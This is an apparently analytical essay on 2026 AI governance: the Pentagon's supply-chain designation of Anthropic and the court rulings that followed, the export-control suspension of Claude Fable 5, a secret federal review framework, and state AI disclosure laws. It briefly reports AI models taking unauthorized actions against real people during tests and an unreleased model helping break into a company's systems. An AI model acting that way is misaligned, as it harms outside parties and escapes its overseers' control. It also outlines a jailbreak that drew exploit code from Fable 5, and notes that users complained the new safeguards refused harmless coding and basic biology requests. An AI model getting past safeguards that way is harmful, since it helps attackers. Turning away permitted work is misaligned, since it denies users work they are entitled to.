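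India is closer than China to the situation critics fear, because it has competitive elections and courts that sometimes rule against the government. However, the V-Dem Institute has called it an "electoral autocracy" in recent years, a label the Indian government rejects. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) presents the withdrawal of the permission requirement as evidence of an agile government. The episode also shows how little process the ministry needed, since it could demand permission for a whole technology in a two-page letter and exempt startups in a social media post.

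The retreat is only limited evidence of protection for speech, because the law firm notes describe objections that were mainly about innovation, and the revised advisory kept the duties on bias and elections. On March 12, Google said it had begun to restrict Gemini's answers to election questions in India. In December it had announced a similar policy for the American election, so the advisory may not have caused the restriction.

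In 2023 the ministry amended Rule 3(1)(b), which Chandrasekhar later cited against Gemini, to let a government fact-checking unit identify false information online. The Bombay High Court struck down the amendment on September 20, 2024, according to Chambers and Partners. That ruling came almost a year and a half after the amendment, while public criticism ended the AI permission requirement in 14 days.

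## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

Unlike India's government, which wanted tighter limits on AI models, the American government in early 2026 wanted looser ones, at least for its own use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

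### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, mostly from undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms that applied to the military banned the two uses throughout. The department still gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

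That autumn the department demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not adequately address the surveillance AI makes possible. The department held that it "must be the one to decide what functions are safe", as Lin described its position in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. So the two sides disagreed at least partly about who gets to rule out a use.

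On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that Patel mentions, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

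The first threat implied that the company was a danger, and the second that it was indispensable. Lin took this as a sign that the department did not really fear sabotage. The threats are somewhat easier to reconcile than she suggests, since an army can depend on a product while distrusting its maker. But both pressured Anthropic to accept the new term, and the second was arguably more drastic because it would have forced the company to do work it objected to. Hegseth chose the designation, so the courts never had to decide whether the act could compel such work.

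Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letter arrived on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

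### Two laws against hostile suppliers

The department made two designations under two laws. Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried that a global electronics industry left military networks open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and extends similar powers to the heads of other agencies. Patel probably has this newer law in mind when he mentions Huawei.

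| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| How | sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach | national security systems | an agency's information technology, including subcontractors' work |
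| Advance notice to the supplier | none in the statute itself | yes, except in urgent cases |
| Court | federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling in 2026 | unlawful (August 27) | lawful, 2 to 1 (September 25) |

Under both laws, the official must first state in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Legally, a designation has little effect on a company's other business. The government's lawyers told Lin that military contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers, according to the legal note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. But Hegseth never withdrew the ban, and customers had to decide what to do before any lawyer explained it. More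 than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic, itself a litigant, estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, but Lin suspended them before anyone could test that forecast. Still, like Carr's podcast remark about Kimmel, Hegseth's post led companies to react before anyone had a formal order to challenge.

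### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and decided nearly every claim in Anthropic's favour on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied § 3252 beyond its meaning. She read the statute as addressing covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

The department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. He argued that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

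Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The company answered that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government's lawyers then dropped the point and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the department tests each new Claude model before using it.

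Officials' later behaviour also counted against them. By April the White House was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, a new model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext, though she left the department free to choose another supplier.

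### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

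Anthropic argued that a supply-chain risk requires ill intent, because Congress wrote § 4713 against hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed, largely because of how it read two verbs. (CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, supported Anthropic in court.) The judges took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition includes a motive, so the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model and denies those tasks to the user.

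Katsas also found a factual basis for the risk, since Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over an operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin described what seem to be the same episodes but considered them much less serious. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive commented to a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

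Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as a description of "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes not just a risk but a certainty once it is willing and able to enforce a limit the department finds unreasonable. This is a strong objection because much software comes with terms of use. The law still requires officials to consider less intrusive measures, but Lin found that Hegseth had met the matching requirement in § 3252 with boilerplate, so this safeguard may offer little protection.

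The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement. Both courts also had to decide whether the department had violated the First Amendment, which depends on why it acted. Katsas thought it acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term. Lin thought that the refusal alone would not have led to such measures, and that officials wanted to punish the company for publicly criticizing them. Michael gave both reasons in his memorandum. Lin's account fits the insults and the ban on all commercial activity much better, but the contract dispute alone could explain the narrower exclusion from military systems.

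The courts also disagreed about procedure. Katsas found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) told his court that one determination, dated March 3, did not reach the company until March 19.

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, before the full court if necessary. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

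### The department's best argument

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that an army cannot safely depend on a supplier that may withdraw or object in the middle of a war. He agrees with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. That would be a terrible arrangement if an officer had only minutes to stop an incoming missile.

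The danger was probably smaller than this suggests. The two limits were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, and it could not see how the department used Claude. It could have complained or sued, but it could not have stopped an operation. This reasoning does not apply to the refusals that Anthropic trains into its models, because they take effect during use and nobody can list them all in advance. Testing reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

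Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, objects on democratic grounds. Even a term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and Luckey wants elected leaders, not company executives, to decide. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who opposes the designation, concedes that such worries could justify ending the contract. But he points to a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies that restrict military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. He adds that a far-sighted secretary might welcome limits that also bind a less scrupulous successor.

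The need for a dependable supplier is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. That need also partly supports the narrower designation, because a contractor could build Claude into a military system and leave the department dependent on Anthropic with no contract of its own to cancel. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department chose a "rarely used" law over the ordinary channels. The need for a dependable supplier doesn't justify making a contractor stop using Claude for its civilian customers, or making the Federal Housing Finance Agency give it up.

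### What follows for AI safety laws

Patel concludes from the dispute that officials would use powers designed for AI in much the same way. The dispute supports him on two points. Officials had a motive to punish an uncooperative company, and they stretched a law about sabotage to cover a contract term, which two of three appeals judges approved.

Other commentators accused safety advocates of hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and then opposed it once they saw it. Wiblin, who has called for more oversight of AI for years, replied in March 2026 that the form and terms of government involvement matter. He said someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people pass.

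That answers the charge of hypocrisy but not Patel's complaint. He too sided with Anthropic, and signed a brief supporting it, but he worries that a corrupt official will eventually hold the office and be able to abuse its power. Supporters of regulation therefore have to show that a law can make such abuse difficult. The two designations are slight evidence that it can. Hegseth used two laws against the same company at the same time. The designation under the law that requires an "adversary" failed in court, while the one under the law that covers "any person" survived. But different judges decided the two cases, and Lin might have ruled for Anthropic under either law.

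The dispute also illustrates the simpler reply to Patel, that officials can misuse laws that have nothing to do with AI safety. Hegseth could have made the same threats on February 24 even if Congress had rejected every AI safety bill.

New powers could still be harmful. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms and still sell Claude to almost everyone else. If it had needed a licence for each model, refusing might have put its whole business at risk. The government came closer to that kind of power in June 2026, with an order against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

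Congress might have prevented the dispute by banning mass surveillance with AI and requiring a human decision before a weapon kills. The department asked for all lawful uses, and these laws would have made both contested uses unlawful, leaving Anthropic little to refuse. Patel favours a ban on AI mass surveillance by the government. Most of his objections to a regulator don't apply to such a law, because it would take power away from officials.

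## Voluntary review of AI models and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI security that seemed to rule out licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which had once restricted encryption software, to Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for all users worldwide.

### The order of June 2

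The administration had opposed AI regulation until April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes panic over Mythos and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its abilities. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug".

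Trump chose a milder approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the NSA would use the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next.

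Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because officials can still use other laws to support a licensing system, even though they can't cite this section. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have and states that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

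An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May but cancelled it hours beforehand. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) writes that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly stopped it. The loudest objection was that the review would slow American companies in the race with China. Some people also feared that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

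The length of the review matters because a model loses its lead quickly. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that AI companies rely on the few months before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If a finished model would lead the market for 120 days, a 30-day wait would use up a quarter of that time, and a 90-day wait three quarters. The loss is smaller if the company needs the time for its own tests or if rivals have to wait too, though a Chinese rival would not have to.

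### Fable 5 goes offline

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations.

The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

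Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose chief executive had raised concerns with the Treasury secretary, according to The Next Web (2026). The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. Anthropic had already warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

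This is a good answer to the Amazon report's findings, but officials may have been worried about what the next jailbreak would show. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one kind of behaviour and that no tester had found a universal one. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), had little sympathy for the company, writing that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe it.

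According to *The White House Is Making Up Its Rules for AI in Real Time* (2026), after almost a week of negotiations the White House was still saying that Anthropic had behaved recklessly, while a person close to the company said it had broken no rule. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

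Anthropic had by then added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. But it blocks more harmless coding requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained about refusals of basic biology questions.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government. It would:

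- give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- report serious jailbreaks quickly
- share its reports on hackers and other misuse before publishing them
- provide staff and computing power for the government's tests.

None of these promises concerns what Claude says about politics. The gain in safety may have been small, since Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

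### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on June 26. Instead it began with a "limited preview". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news" and said the government had requested it. About 20 organizations that the White House had approved got access to the most powerful version, according to the law firm Steptoe. The list was not public, and nobody could apply to join it.

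The government issued no formal order this time. The Al Habtoor Research Centre says the request came with a personal warning call from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. OpenAI complied but, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The full release followed on July 9.

The White House said that week that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Lutnick, however, had written that the government worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because only Anthropic's models were under a formal control that the government had to lift. But OpenAI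 had held back its model for almost two weeks at officials' request, so the White House's denial is true only in a narrow sense. Altman afterwards called the process "very productive".

### A framework that the public cannot read

On August 4 the White House showed the finished framework to representatives of more than a dozen companies. It had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, especially for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

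| | Executive order | Framework, as reported | Directive of June 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | those above a secret threshold for cyber capability | closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Who decides | the NSA director, after consulting other officials | officials from several agencies | the Commerce Department |
| Time limit | up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model | up to 30 days before release | none known; lifted after 18 days |
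| Criteria for release | none | none known | none in the letter, by Anthropic's account |
| Appeal | no enforceable rights | none known | no special procedure known |

The reported framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and so exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some American developers of open models are still unhappy, because customers may prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed. During a review, a company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model. This would address a real danger, since an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into another company's systems in July, but it would also make the review more expensive.

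In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. By then large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the government's records, sued for them, and received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders did not know which models it covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

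Some of the secrecy is sensible because, as Tillipman points out, developers who knew the test questions would train their models to pass. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish what a model has to achieve and how a company can challenge the result. The government already had a more open arrangement at CAISI, which had completed more than 40 assessments under publicly announced agreements with AI companies. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

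### What a company risks by refusing

The order contains no penalty for a developer that stays out of the review. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks companies have no real choice once the White House decides that a model endangers national security. She calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system", according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

The biggest risk is another export-control directive. The Commerce Department can issue one whether or not a company has joined the framework, and the directive in the Fable case took effect quickly. A lawsuit would be difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute in this field, exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual judicial review, though a company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution. With a lead of only a few months, a model could also lose most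 of its value before the company won its case.

Cooperating with the government does not remove the risk either. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government before releasing the model, and still received the directive three days after the launch. Neil Chilson, a former White House AI adviser, said the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head" without saying when or why it might fall.

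A company that refuses review might also lose government business. Tillipman describes how this could happen without a licensing law. A federal agency that buys AI software usually can't judge a new model's cyber capabilities itself, so it may give a higher score to bidders whose model has been through the government's review. Later it may make the review a condition of the contract. Contractors would then require the review from their own suppliers, including AI companies that never signed a government contract.

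She predicted this in June, before the framework existed, but there are precedents. The government's security reviews for cloud services began as White House guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to federal agencies, and Congress later wrote the programme into law. After Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government, the Energy Department added a contract clause about it that also binds subcontractors.

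### Is it licensing?

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called it de facto licensing and expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules.

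Adam Conner reaches the same conclusion from the left in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election, or holding back one company's model while letting through one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but without public rules, outsiders would have trouble finding out.

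Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

The strongest evidence for the licensing view is the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI wanted an open release but gave it up after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which comes close to de facto licensing. The Fable directive was not voluntary even in name. It is less clear whether the August framework has the same force, because no large developer is publicly known to have refused a review. If one released a powerful model without a review and the government did nothing, Ball and Conner's description would look too strong.

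Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that it is misleading to picture the government imposing itself on industry. A chokepoint is a step in production or distribution that few actors control, which gives them control over the whole process. Under the order, access to new models could become a chokepoint. The order does not define "trusted partner" or say when the partners' early access ends, so the government and a developer could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. Developers also help design the framework, and the order mentions no other outside group. The largest developers might accept government control in exchange for protection from competitors, much as Stigler would have expected.

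Events since June support only part of this. Officials approved a private list of customers for GPT-5.6, and the large companies saw the framework first. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within weeks, and OpenAI publicly opposed making such access lists permanent. The framework also leaves out open models, which gives smaller developers a way around the supposed chokepoint.

Others object that the review is voluntary. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped* (2026) argues that a voluntary system cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound", the one a safety rule most needs to reach. It proposes mandatory review for cyber capabilities in particular, which it says are easier to test than most other dangers because a model either can exploit a flaw or can't. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*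 (2026) also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Anthropic also wants compulsory rules. In its statement on the directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Such a law might give officials less arbitrary power than they have now, because they would have to name a criterion and a judge could ask whether the model failed it. But it would also make the power to block models permanent, and if its terms were as vague as those in the reported framework, it would be the kind of law Patel warned about. The James Madison Institute worries that an administration could then demand concessions, including limits on speech, in return for approval.

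In the Fable case, export controls were enough to take a model off the market. Like the Pentagon dispute, the case shows that officials can act against a developer without an AI safety law.

### Pretext, sincere fear or fear of blame

Several facts suggest that the stated reason was a pretext. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over its limits on military use of Claude, and Sacks had called the company "woke" and "leftist". The letter gave no details, and officials left other models with the same capabilities on the market. They also banned foreigners from using Fable 5, a measure poorly suited to stopping hackers because it would apply to a British employee of Anthropic but not to an American criminal. Ball could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

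But the ban on foreigners may reflect the law officials had available, since export controls are about foreign access. Relations had also been improving. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that in May the White House was moving toward welcoming Anthropic back because its models were too powerful to ignore. Two weeks after the directive, officials restricted OpenAI too, which had no comparable quarrel with them. They lifted the controls on Anthropic once it made a technical change that addressed the reported jailbreak. Lutnick's full sentence about Fable 5 referred to "alignment across the US Government", which more likely meant agreement among agencies than a demand about content. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that the model now had "alignment" with American interests.

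Sincere fear of cyberattacks explains this pattern better, and events that summer suggest the fear had some basis. In July Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 against real people and organizations during its tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of the risk to ordinary users. They also came after the directive, so they can't have been the reason for it.

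Fear of blame probably played a part too. Once Amazon's chief executive had warned a cabinet secretary, an official who did nothing would have been blamed if an attack followed, while Anthropic and its customers would suffer most of the harm from a needless ban. But unlike an unapproved drug, Fable 5 already had many users, who noticed at once that it was gone. That may be one reason the ban lasted less than three weeks. A review before release might cause longer delays, because no users would be losing a model they already had.

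Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If the directive was a pretext, internal messages might show officials looking for a reason to act against Anthropic before they heard from Amazon. If officials sincerely feared an attack, there should be some record of them asking whether other models posed the same danger. If they acted mainly from fear of blame, they may have acted before anyone assessed the jailbreak and relented once CAISI vouched for the safeguards.

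Future cases will also help show whether officials favour some companies. Anthropic has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easy the technique is to find. If officials treated two companies very differently after jailbreaks with similar scores, favouritism would be much harder to deny.

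The June 12 letter and the messages around it would be the most useful evidence about the Fable case. In the Pentagon dispute, the court examined an official memorandum containing complaints about Anthropic's behaviour in the press. Anthropic negotiated an end to the June dispute, so officials have not had to explain the directive to a judge.

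## State laws that require AI developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that require companies to publish how they handle the worst risks, keep to what they published, and tell the state about serious incidents. Officials can sue companies that don't comply. The laws let a company release a model without anyone's approval, and they give state officials no power to review it first. The federal government began reviewing models before release in 2026.

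### How the release bans disappeared

California's first attempt was stricter. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and required them to be able to shut the model down. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated large models even when nobody used them for anything risky.

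Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasized transparency. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based his next bill on that report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That bill, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

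New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The original bill banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, drops the ban and limits fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the final version.

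Lobbying explains some of this. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after pressure from the technology industry. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. If this was regulatory capture, it mostly weakened the rules. It doesn't look like the kind Stigler described, in which a rule keeps new competitors out, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies that are already large.

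### What companies must do

The three laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and a large frontier developer as a company that trains one and has annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards and protects its models from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, usually every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and the fines in these laws don't apply to them.

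The main differences are in the texts of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
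| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | same as New York |
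| Who can sue for the fine | attorney general | attorney general | attorney general |
| Statement a large developer must file to operate | none | every two years | every year |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the developer's documents without redactions, though the developer may require that the documents stay on its premises. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. An auditor who thinks the framework is too lax can't stop a release.

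### The definition of catastrophic risk

Patel warned that a government could make terms such as "autonomy risk" mean whatever it wanted. "Catastrophic risk" sounds just as elastic, but all three laws define it fairly tightly. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

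- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes dangers from information that is already public in much the same form, and a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. Patel's example of a chatbot that calls the president's tariffs a mistake would not qualify, because political persuasion is not on the list. A model's refusal to help with surveillance would not qualify either.

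The weakest word in these laws is "material", because none of them specifies how likely a disaster has to be. An official could argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is material. California also tells judges to interpret its law "liberally". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that New York's original bill had a narrower test, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

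A broad reading of "catastrophic" does limited damage in a disclosure law, though. If an official persuades a judge that some remote risk is catastrophic, the company has to assess it and write about it. Under a licensing law, the official could use the same argument to keep the model off the market. That is why "unreasonable risk" in SB 1047 was a more dangerous phrase than anything in SB 53.

### What a hostile attorney general could do

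Attorneys general in these states are elected politicians, so one could plausibly want to punish an AI company because its owner funds his opponents' campaigns. All three states elected Democrats to the office in 2022, so a company with a prominent Republican owner would have the most reason to worry.

His easiest target might be the company's own framework. The laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise of "rigorous testing" leaves him room to argue that the company broke it. A cautious company will therefore promise less, or promise only things that are easy to prove, which protects it from him but makes the framework less useful for safety.

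He could also sue a developer for making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, which the laws forbid. This provision comes closest to policing opinion, because experts disagree about those risks. He could sue an enemy for calling a model harmless and ignore a friend who said the same. The company would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it would have to pay lawyers to argue it.

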